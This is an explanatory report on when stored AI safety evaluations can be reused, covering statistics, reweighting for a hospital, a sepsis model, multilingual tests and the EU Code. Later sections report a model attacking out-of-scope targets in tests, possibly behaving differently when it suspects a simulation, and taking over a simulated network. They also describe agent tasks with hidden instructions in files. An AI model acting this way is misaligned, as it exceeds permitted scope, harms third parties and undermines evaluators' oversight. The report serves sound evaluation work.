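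All these methods need a trusted reference. For an open model, the hospital can run the published weights itself. It can then also use other tests, such as one in *DiFR* that checks where the service's answer ranks among about 100 answers from the local copy. For a closed model, someone has to collect the reference when the laboratory runs its test. The 2,000 stored answers in the hospital's record are only a partial substitute, because one answer per question doesn't show how much answers vary when the model stays the same. If the laboratory saved nothing else, the hospital can reliably detect only changes that happen after it starts its own monitoring. Evaluators could easily solve this by storing a few hundred repeated answers with each record.

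None of these checks measures safety. Sending the letter "x" won't reveal a new filter that acts only on questions about drugs, and new hardware alone may cause an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using frequent, cheap checks to decide when to investigate further. An alarm would give the hospital a reason to rerun some of the safety questions, but even after a pass, it would still need to test its own changes.

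### When reuse costs less than retesting

Suppose a check costs C, a retest costs R, and wrongly relying on the old result would cause harm worth H. If p is the chance that the old result is wrong for the new system even though the check found no problem, reuse pays when:

C + p × H < R

For example, if the check costs $5,000, the retest costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $1 million, reuse is cheaper when 5,000 + 1,000,000p is below 50,000, which means when p is below 4.5%.

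This assumes that a retest would catch the problem. If it would miss 20% of problems, retesting prevents only $800,000 of expected harm for each $1 million at stake, and the break-even chance rises to about 5.6%. H must include harm to patients as well as the hospital's own losses, or the rule will favour reuse too often. Laws or contracts may require a retest regardless of this calculation.

Estimating p is the hard part, because there seem to be no published figures on how often reused safety results turn out to be wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 4.5% would take 66 comparable cases of reuse without an error, by the same calculation as the 59-run bound in the previous section. A registry could collect such cases if users reported what happened after they relied on a record.

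For the hospital's own test, the rule usually favours retesting. The answers cost about $42 to generate and take 67 hours to grade, so the total is roughly $6,700 if a clinician's time costs $100 an hour. Even if the check were free, with the same $1 million of possible harm, reuse would be worthwhile only if p were below about 0.7%. Reuse makes more sense for expensive tests of agents, unless the possible harm is correspondingly larger.

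### How many questions a retest needs

Suppose the hospital now wants evidence that a new version's failure rate is at most 1 percentage point higher than model A's 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of approving a version that is really 1 point worse, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is really as good as model A. The standard normal values for these two requirements are 1.645 and 0.842. The square of their sum, called K here, is about 6.183.

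If the record includes item-level results, the hospital can put the same questions to the new version and compare the answers one by one. Questions that both versions pass or both fail cancel out, so only disagreements add noise. If the versions disagree on a share d of the questions, and the margin is m, the number of questions needed is:

n = K × d / m²

With d = 1% and m = 1 percentage point, this is 6.183 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or about 619 questions.

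If the record has only the overall score, the hospital has to compare two separate rates, each with its own sampling error. With a failure rate f and N questions in the old test:

n = f(1 − f) / (m²/K − f(1 − f)/N)

Here f(1 − f) is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and N is 2,000. The denominator is 0.000016175 − 0.0000098, which gives about 3,075 questions, five times as many. The original test has only 2,000, so the hospital would need over 1,000 new questions of the same kind. If the old test had used fewer than about 1,200 questions, no number of new ones would be enough, because the error in the old score would by itself exceed the margin.

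However, the figure of 619 is too low, because it implies only about six disagreements, perhaps three new failures and three improvements, and the normal approximation behind the formula is unreliable with so few. If the hospital found no disagreements, the approximation would give an error of zero, as though the result were certain.

With so few disagreements, the comparison needs an exact method, which uses binomial probabilities. The simplest one ignores improvements and tests whether new failures alone could be as common as 1%. If the true rate of new failures is 0.5%, this test takes about 1,940 questions, and the new version passes if it has no more than 12 new failures. An exact method that also counts improvements can use fewer questions, though probably still more than 619.

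The disagreement rate is also a guess until the hospital runs the test. At 2%, the first formula gives 1,237 questions. At the 9.6% that Kaya found for one 8-bit copy, it gives more than 5,900, though ordinary questions would probably produce fewer disagreements. This test takes little compute, so the hospital should rerun all 2,000 questions and compare the new answers with the stored ones. Testing fewer items matters more when each item is a long task for an agent.

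### Predicting a full score from selected questions

Evaluators can sometimes shorten a test further by using the stored answers of many other models. Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, treats each answer as depending on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which only the difference between the two matters:

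P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the two are equal, and an 88% chance if θ is 2 units higher than b. In a safety test, "correct" would mean harmless, and θ would measure how reliably the model gives harmless answers.

More elaborate versions add a discrimination value for each question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also includes the chance of guessing correctly. Researchers estimate all these values from a table of stored answers, with one row per model and one column per question. They then keep the values fixed, ask a new model a few of the questions, and find the θ that best fits its answers. With that θ, they use the formula to predict how the model would do on the rest.

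*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that the most informative questions have high discrimination and a difficulty close to the model's ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one answer is P(1 − P), where P is the tested model's chance of passing the question. This is 0.25 for a question the model has an even chance of passing, but only about 0.02 for one it passes 98% of the time. An adaptive test therefore chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Item response theory is less helpful for safety tests that models nearly always pass, because each answer gives little information.

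Another approach is to choose a fixed subset that represents the whole test. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes one such method, tinyBenchmarks, which sorts questions into 100 clusters according to which models passed them. It keeps the question nearest the centre of each cluster, called an anchor, and weights it by the size of the cluster. If one of the hospital's 2,000 questions represented a cluster of 30, failing it would add 1.5 percentage points to a simple weighted estimate of the failure rate, which is a large change when that rate is 2%.

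Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapt this approach to a collection that keeps growing, as a registry does. They fix the values of the existing anchors and place each new test on the same scale. Re-estimating every value whenever a new test arrives would take more and more work, and it would shift the scale, so old ability scores could no longer be compared with new ones. They tried their method on 395 models with six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted score differed from the full score by 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

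A random sample of the same size ranked models nearly as well. The table gives the rank correlation with the full leaderboard results, where 1 means the same order.

| Questions per dataset | Random sample | Fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Most of the saving at 100 questions or more therefore comes from accepting a less precise answer, which an evaluator can do without a statistical model. An average error of 2 to 3 points may be acceptable for ranking models by general knowledge, but it is too large to tell a 2% failure rate from a 3% one. Random sampling can also miss the failures entirely, which would happen about 13% of the time with a random 100 of the hospital's questions.

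The method also needs many reference models. Habba and colleagues found that 25 were enough for MMLU, but the leaderboard needed about 100 for reliable predictions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents the OpenEval registry, where the number of models ranges from 11 to 252 per dataset, so some of its tests may have too few. The hospital's test is private and its record covers one model, so the stored answers would allow a comparison with a new version of model A but wouldn't support item response theory.

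Evaluators can also use stored answers from many models to find bad questions before selecting a subset. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* measures how strongly success on each question correlates with success on the rest of the test. The correlation was 0.84 for one MMLU question but near zero or negative for two others, which can indicate ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

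The same paper found a deeper flaw in a task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. The questions ask which animal another animal is afraid of. They fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answer, and every question in one cluster had the answer "sheep". The scores therefore reflected both a model's ability to reason and which animals it tended to name. A subset that predicts the full score accurately would reproduce this flaw.

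### Whether old subsets work for unusual models

A subset of questions chosen using older models works for a new model only if the questions' relative difficulty stays about the same. Some evidence suggests that it often does. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used results from 122 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, then repeated the estimates leaving out each developer's models in turn. The estimates stayed fairly stable.

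A new model may also be much stronger or weaker than the reference models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that the anchors may then include too few questions near the new model's level to estimate its ability well, and proposes generating new questions as needed. *Zipbench* (2026), which presents shortened versions of more than 100 tests, stresses the value of a diverse set of reference models and acknowledges that a compact subset can't preserve everything in the full test.

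Models with unusual combinations of strengths are harder to handle. Researchers can estimate several abilities for each model instead of one, as Habba and colleagues do, but small tests may not have enough data for this. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried it on 14 smaller tests and checked whether repeated runs of the estimation agreed, using a measure that should be close to 1. With two abilities per model, the measure was 1.02 for one test and between 1.48 and 2.24 for the other 13, so the estimates for those 13 were too unstable to use.

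A subset may be least reliable after a model has been modified, when a retest matters most. For example, model A, after training on leaflets about overdoses, might start to fail questions that were easy for every reference model. If none of those questions were among the anchors, the prediction would not reflect the new failures. None of these studies appears to have tested this with safety questions, but it follows from how the method works.

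The hospital could guard against this by adding randomly chosen questions from outside the subset. If the method predicts a 2% failure rate, 300 random questions should produce about six failures. If that prediction were correct, fifteen or more failures would occur only about once in 700 tries, so the hospital would have good reason to abandon the subset and run the full test.

### The limit for rare harms

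Neither a shorter test nor a cleverly chosen one can show that a serious harm is very rare. The calculation behind the 59-run bound applies to single answers too. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000 trials without a failure

A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail at least once in 30,000 trials about 26% of the time. A clean result on all 2,000 of the hospital's questions would only show that the failure rate is below about 15 in 10,000.

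Generating 30,000 answers would cost the hospital only about $630 at the earlier rate, but a clinician would need 1,000 hours to grade them. An AI judge would be faster, but finding no harmful answers would be weak evidence of safety unless the judge missed very few of them. The trials also have to be independent and represent what patients will ask. Running the same 2,000 questions 15 times wouldn't count as 30,000 independent trials, because a model that answers a question safely once will probably do so again.

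Item response theory can't compensate for using fewer items when failures are rare, because the stored answers contain too few failures to estimate item difficulty. Experts who search for failures can show that a rare harm is possible, but their success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary patients would encounter it.

Pooling records can help more. If three laboratories each asked the same system 10,000 different questions, drawn from the same kind of patient conversations and scored by the same rules, they could together reach a bound that none could reach by itself. The pooled result would still apply only to the system they tested. If that system then changed in a way that put the result in doubt, re-establishing the bound through testing alone would take another 30,000 trials.

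## Applying a result to a different deployment

Suppose the hospital uses the same system as the laboratory, with model A accessed through the same online service, the same output filter and no system prompt. The 2% failure rate can still be wrong for its patients, because the rate also depends on what people ask.

### What differs when the system stays the same

| Difference | In the test | At the hospital | What must hold for the result to carry over |
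|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Evaluators writing as patients | Patients, some of them frightened or confused | Patients' wording doesn't make the model fail more often |
| Languages | English | English and several others | The model is as safe in the others |
| Subject matter | Mostly general questions | Mostly medical and self-harm questions | Failure rates are similar for all subjects, or the hospital can correct for the difference |
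| Length of use | One question at a time | Long conversations | Earlier messages don't make later answers worse |
| Stakes | A harmful answer adds one to a count | A harmful answer may injure someone | The laboratory counted everything the hospital would call harmful |
| Connected data | None | Letters and test results that patients paste in | These documents don't cause new kinds of failure |
| Human checks | None | A nurse reviews some answers | The nurse corrects errors and adds none |

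To estimate the failure rate for its own patients from the stored results, the hospital needs five premises:

1. The system is the one the laboratory tested.
2. Within each category of question, the model fails as often at the hospital as it did in the test.
3. The hospital knows what share of its questions will fall into each category.
4. The test covered every category that patients will ask about.
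5. "Harmful" means the same thing in both places.

The hospital can correct a bad guess about the shares once it has seen some real questions. It is worse off if the model fails more often on real patients' self-harm questions than on the laboratory's, because it could not tell this from the record.

Longer conversations also make the failure rate per conversation more relevant than the rate per answer. If a conversation contains ten questions and each answer independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, about 18% of conversations will include at least one harmful answer. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that figure, but long conversations also add risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can.

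A human check, by contrast, would reduce the share of answers that harm patients. If the nurse reviewed every answer and caught three-quarters of the harmful ones, that share would be only 0.5%. The record contains no evidence about the nurse, so the hospital would have to measure for itself what share of harmful answers the nurse catches.

### Recalculating the 2% for the hospital's patients

The hospital runs a large mental health service and expects 10% of questions to be general, 60% medical and 30% about self-harm. It can reweight the result by averaging the stored failure rates again using its own mix of questions.

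| Category | Failure rate | Share of test | Adds to test rate | Share at hospital | Adds to hospital rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1% | 80% | 0.8 points | 10% | 0.1 points |
| Medical | 4% | 15% | 0.6 points | 60% | 2.4 points |
| Self-harm | 12% | 5% | 0.6 points | 30% | 3.6 points |
| All | | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 6.1% |

The hospital should expect about 61 harmful answers per 1,000 questions instead of 20, even though the model is no worse in any category.

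The new estimate is also less certain. More than half of the 6.1% comes from self-harm questions, and the laboratory asked only 100 of those. The standard error rises from 0.31 to about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.8% to 8.4%.

Without the breakdown of failures by category, the hospital could hardly have estimated its own failure rate. Suppose it knew the size of each category and the total of 40 failures, but not which categories the failures were in. Its rate could then be anywhere from 0.25%, if all 40 were on general questions, to 12%, if all 40 were on self-harm questions.

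Reweighting corrects for differences in the mix of categories, but not for differences in the questions within each category. Suppose 100 of the 300 medical questions were about drug doses, and the model failed 10 of those (10%) and 2 of the other 200 (1%). If half of the hospital's medical questions are about doses, the model's failure rate there is 5.5% on medical questions instead of 4%, and 7.0% overall instead of 6.1%. The hospital could correct for this too if it had the item-level results, but finer categories contain fewer questions, so their failure rates are less certain.

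Regrouping the stored answers won't help if the hospital's questions differ from the test's in a way the test never varied. If every test question was clear and in English, the answers can't show how the model handles a confused message in Farsi. The hospital also can't be sure before launch what mix of questions it will get. It could estimate the mix from past calls and messages to staff, but people may ask a machine things they wouldn't ask a nurse.

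### When some questions are of a kind nobody tested

Now suppose that a further kind of question, from parents about medicines for small children, will make up 20% of all traffic. The test had none of these. The other 80% has the mix above. If u is the unknown failure rate on the parents' questions, the overall rate is:

0.8 × 6.1% + 0.2 × u = 4.9% + 0.2 × u

Since u could be anything from 0% to 100%, the hospital knows only that the overall rate is between 4.9% and 24.9%. Even this range is correct only if the 6.1% is exact.

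The record gives no reason to assume that the model is no worse on the parents' questions than on self-harm, its worst category so far, although that assumption would lower the upper limit to 7.3%. A small test would be much better than relying on this assumption. If the hospital asked 59 representative parents' questions and the model passed them all, the 95% upper limit on u would be just under 5%, as in the earlier calculation for training runs. The overall rate would then be between 4.9% and 5.9%. A clinician could grade 59 answers in about two hours, so the hospital should probably test these questions before it retests anything else.

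### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals have long faced a similar problem with an older kind of AI. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation, which is a test by outsiders on patients the developer had not used. Their study and several later ones found that the model poorly separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and that its risk estimates were inaccurate.

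The usual measure of how well such a model separates patients is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model as a formula with fixed coefficients, so retraining can't explain the spread. Differences in the studies' methods may explain some of it.

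A newer study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that doubt by using one method throughout. It followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study focused on the second version, which Epic released in 2022. For each health system, the researchers found the score threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

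| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version still ranked patients well at outside sites, with AUROCs close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported at three sites of its own. It beat the old version everywhere. After accounting for how common sepsis was in each group, Wong and colleagues also found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

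The thresholds did not transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed more cases than the intended 40%, probably many more.

The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis can also change when the model is equally good in both places. It depends on how common sepsis is:

share correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here, s is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, f is the share of other patients it wrongly flags, and p is the share of patients with sepsis. At Emory, s was 60%, f was about 6% and p was 3.5%, so about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis. If s and f had been the same at MetroHealth, where p was 1.8%, only about 15% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. Reweighting by category rests on the same idea, that the result depends on the mix of people.

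The last column of the table shows how a hospital's routines can limit a model. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases there, but a hospital that relied on that figure alone would expect too much, because the model caught only about 42% of all cases, compared with 54% at Emory.

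The new version may be less portable than the study suggests, for two reasons. Every site tuned the model on its own past patients before using it, so the study does not show how an untuned copy would have performed. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted clinicians to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would inflate the measured accuracy. This effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the launch.

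Model A did worse on self-harm questions than on general ones. This finding is the nearest equivalent to the ranking, and it is more likely to hold at another hospital than the exact figure of 12%.

### The same questions in other languages

The best evidence on whether safety results carry over between languages comes from a joint test by the AAIMES Network, the group of government testing bodies mentioned earlier. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The team translated over 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language checked the AI judge's verdicts.

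On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results for both models, so an English result was a useful first guess for the other languages. However, when failures are uncommon, a gap of that size can greatly increase the failure rate. If 90% of answers were acceptable in English and 80% in another language, the failure rate would double from 10% to 20%.

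Results also varied widely around the averages. Jailbreak protection was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one and about 14% for the other. A hospital therefore can't apply one fixed correction to an English result.

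The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge passed because of the warning. A hospital with French-speaking patients couldn't rely on a 2% failure rate from this judge, since it was wrong on about 8% of French answers.

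A result applies to a different deployment only if "harmful" means the same thing in both places. The Canadian team working on Cantonese, for example, translated the prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so under Canadian law.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are only indicative. They come from one run per language, few graders and translations that sometimes kept foreign names and references. The report also doesn't show which model got which results, so they can't help anyone choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that Kenya, which took part in the exercise, did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A country in that position learns how two models, tested in its language,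 handled a list of harms chosen by others. That list may omit the harms that matter most there.

Some evidence suggests that strong commercial models are more consistent across languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested nine models in all 24 official EU languages by having them play multi-turn dialogue games. The performance gap between widely used languages and those with little training data was large, but almost all of it came from the open models, so capability results for the commercial models carried over fairly well between languages. The games didn't test safety, so a hospital would still need to check how a model answers self-harm questions in each language its patients use.

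### Documents and records the test never included

The network's next joint exercise tested agents, and its design helps show what connected data can change. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send away private data or money. A third group was harmless but vague, such as a request to send information to someone when several people had the same name.

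All three could happen at a hospital where an agent reads letters and sends messages. Two patients with the same name would be enough to cause the last one. A test that gives the agent one tidy file per patient would miss it, even if the model, tools and instructions were the same as the hospital's.

An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it but fails a harmless one if it refuses outright, so a hospital that saw only an overall pass rate couldn't tell whether the agent was careful or merely unhelpful.

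Evaluators can also adapt a shared test to local needs. In this exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which partly answers the criticism of the language exercise. However, the tools were simulated. Seah and colleagues also say the aim was more to improve testing methods than to measure the models, so the tasks are more reusable than the scores.

### Results from tests with safeguards off

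Evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards that every ordinary customer will have. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the task's scope, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

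In its account of a separate incident in July, AISI explains that it disables developers' filters to find out what a model is capable of, and that these conditions don't reflect how the public accesses the model. The result is therefore for a different system from the one the public uses.

That customer can infer that GPT-6 Astra, without the classifiers, sometimes attacks targets without permission. It would be sensible to limit what the model can reach instead of relying on it to stay within scope. AISI found that some attacks continued even after it rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit, which suggests that a clearer system prompt won't be enough to prevent them.

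The customer can't infer that the public version attacks in 29.2% of runs, because the test was run without the public version's classifiers. The rate would be about 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, and 14.6% if they stopped half. The test provides no evidence of how many they would stop, so it doesn't show that the public version is safe either. The rate without classifiers could also be higher than 29.2%. AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

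Even the ranking of the two models may not carry over. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. In AISI's test, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be true because the tasks, the measures and possibly the versions of Astra differed. A customer doing ordinary coding work might reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's result, although OpenAI was testing its own product. A customer that wants an agent for security work should give more weight to AISI's.

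OpenAI also ran many of its other safety tests without the safeguards used with the public model. It drew the questions in its main benchmark from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Both choices probably make the published failure rates higher than most customers would see. The hospital can't reweight these results, because OpenAI doesn't report in the card how common such conversations are. OpenAI ran the tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections on, so a reader of the card has to check the conditions of each result.

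A capability result obtained without safeguards is easier to interpret, because one success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The older model succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs and the newer one in 12 out of 12 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

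The test doesn't establish whether the models could do the same to a real hospital's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with improved scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks by themselves.

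OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI requires extra vetting for wider access, so two customers of the same model may have different filters. A registry record should therefore state the evaluator's level of access.

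Results from tests run without safeguards apply most directly to open models, because whoever runs the weights can leave out the filters. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Once such models are available, the safeguards on today's commercial version will give much less reassurance to an organisation worried about attackers.

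### Testing in context and building on a base

Some researchers conclude from failures like these that the tests that matter are those of a system in real use. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that standard benchmarks, which score fixed outputs, can't capture how users interact with a system or how its data changes over time. They recommend pilots, randomised trials and continuous monitoring, with more effort where the risk is greater. Singapore's AI Safety Institute makes a related case for testing whole systems in realistic environments.

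The alternative is to treat shared results as a base and add local tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance from the international network that supports this approach. The guidance covers settings, scoring and logs so that results from different evaluators can be compared. France's institute also advises evaluators with little money or time to decide first which results would change the decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those show something.

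The disagreement is largely about how stable results are within a category. If a model fails on 12% of self-harm questions wherever people ask them, a stored result is very useful, and the hospital only needs to measure its own mix of questions. If the rate is 5% at one hospital and 25% at another, the stored 12% is of little use to either. The sepsis studies support local testing for thresholds and alarm rates, and the language tests support it for jailbreaks. But both also found results that transferred well enough to be useful.

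Testing only in context has weaknesses too. A single hospital can't ask enough questions to detect rare harms, and a trial with real patients exposes them to the failures it is meant to find. Live use can also distort the measurement, as it may have done with the sepsis alerts. The four health systems couldn't run both versions silently for comparison, because their clinicians already depended on the alerts.

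Building on the stored record therefore seems the better approach, provided that the hospital trusts its own results when they disagree with the record. It could take 300 questions of the tested kinds from its past messages, remove personal details, and put them to model A. At the reweighted rate of 6.1%, about 18 of the answers would be harmful. A count near 18 would support the assumption that the model fails about as often at the hospital as in the test. A count of 35 or more would be unlikely to occur by chance, even allowing for error in the prediction, and the hospital should then stop relying on the stored rates. It would still need a separate test for the parents' questions and for each language.

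The hospital also needs permission to run these tests. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. A hospital that signed such a contract would have to rely on other people's results without being able to check whether they held for its own patients.

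## Laws, certification schemes and company policies that accept earlier evaluations

The hospital can mostly decide for itself how far to trust a stored result. Developers of the most powerful AI models and makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices have less freedom, because laws and industry codes specify when an earlier evaluation still counts and what invalidates it. Registries could borrow from these rules, although some suit AI poorly.

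### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a detailed rule for reusing one AI model's evaluation for another model. The rule is in the Code's safety chapter, which applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. EU law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

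Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

Before a signatory releases such a model, it must identify the systemic risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's Code calls this the full process, and says that developers needn't repeat parts of a model's earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It also lets a developer treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another, the "safe reference model",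 and so skip some duties. The developer has to take these steps:

1. Choose a reference model that has been through the full process, with acceptable risks and a report delivered to the AI Office. A model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without this.
2. Show that it knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. Check that there is no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
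4. Identify the new model's risks and confirm that it foresees no materially different way for harm to occur.
5. Run light-weight benchmarks on the new model. All its scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
6. Confirm that no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would foreseeably raise the risk.
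7. Allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and justify the whole comparison in the Model Report.

The developer compares a new version with the reference model separately for each risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new version that is better at programming might match the reference model on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

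Benchmarks in step 5 can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the reference model gets half of them right. If the two models answered separate random samples of questions, their scores could differ by about 6 percentage points by chance, so a version that was 5 points better could appear equal. Giving both models the same questions would reduce this error.

Step 5 also looks for gains in capability, but some modifications weaken refusals without changing capability. A compressed copy with much weaker refusals, like some of those described earlier, could therefore pass. Step 6 would catch it only if the developer knew about the change. The developer's own evaluations, which the Code still requires, might reveal it.

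The exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny:

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outside evaluators before release | Required, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
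| Updated Model Report every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| The developer's own testing, monitoring and incident reports | Required | Required |

The first row probably saves the most, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

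A model can keep these exemptions only while its reference model still qualifies as one. If the reference model loses that status, for example because a serious incident suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the new model's developer has six months to find another reference model or meet all the requirements it skipped. That is a long time for a model to stay on sale without the outside testing it was exempted from. The developer must act sooner if it finds that the new model's own risks are unacceptable.

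The rule mainly helps a developer with its own later models because of step 2. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about any model it built. For that assumption to extend to a competitor's model used as the reference, the developer would need all the information needed to carry out the full process on that model, including the weights. Few competitors would share this, and a registry record wouldn't provide it, though a good record could supply benchmark scores for step 5.

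The hospital may learn very little from a finding that a new version of model A is "similarly safe". None of the four named risks covers bad medical advice to patients, so the new version could qualify on all four and still give harmful advice more than 2% of the time. The developer might also not publish a summary of its report on the new version.

### When a change creates new duties under the AI Act

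Under EU law, a developer's later versions of a model may not count as new models. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) say that a model's life begins with its main training run and that anything its provider then does to it, including fine-tuning and compression, belongs to the same model. (A provider is whoever places a model or system on the market under its own name.) The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. The Code nevertheless compares individual versions, so a new version must still qualify for any exemptions even if it is legally the same model.

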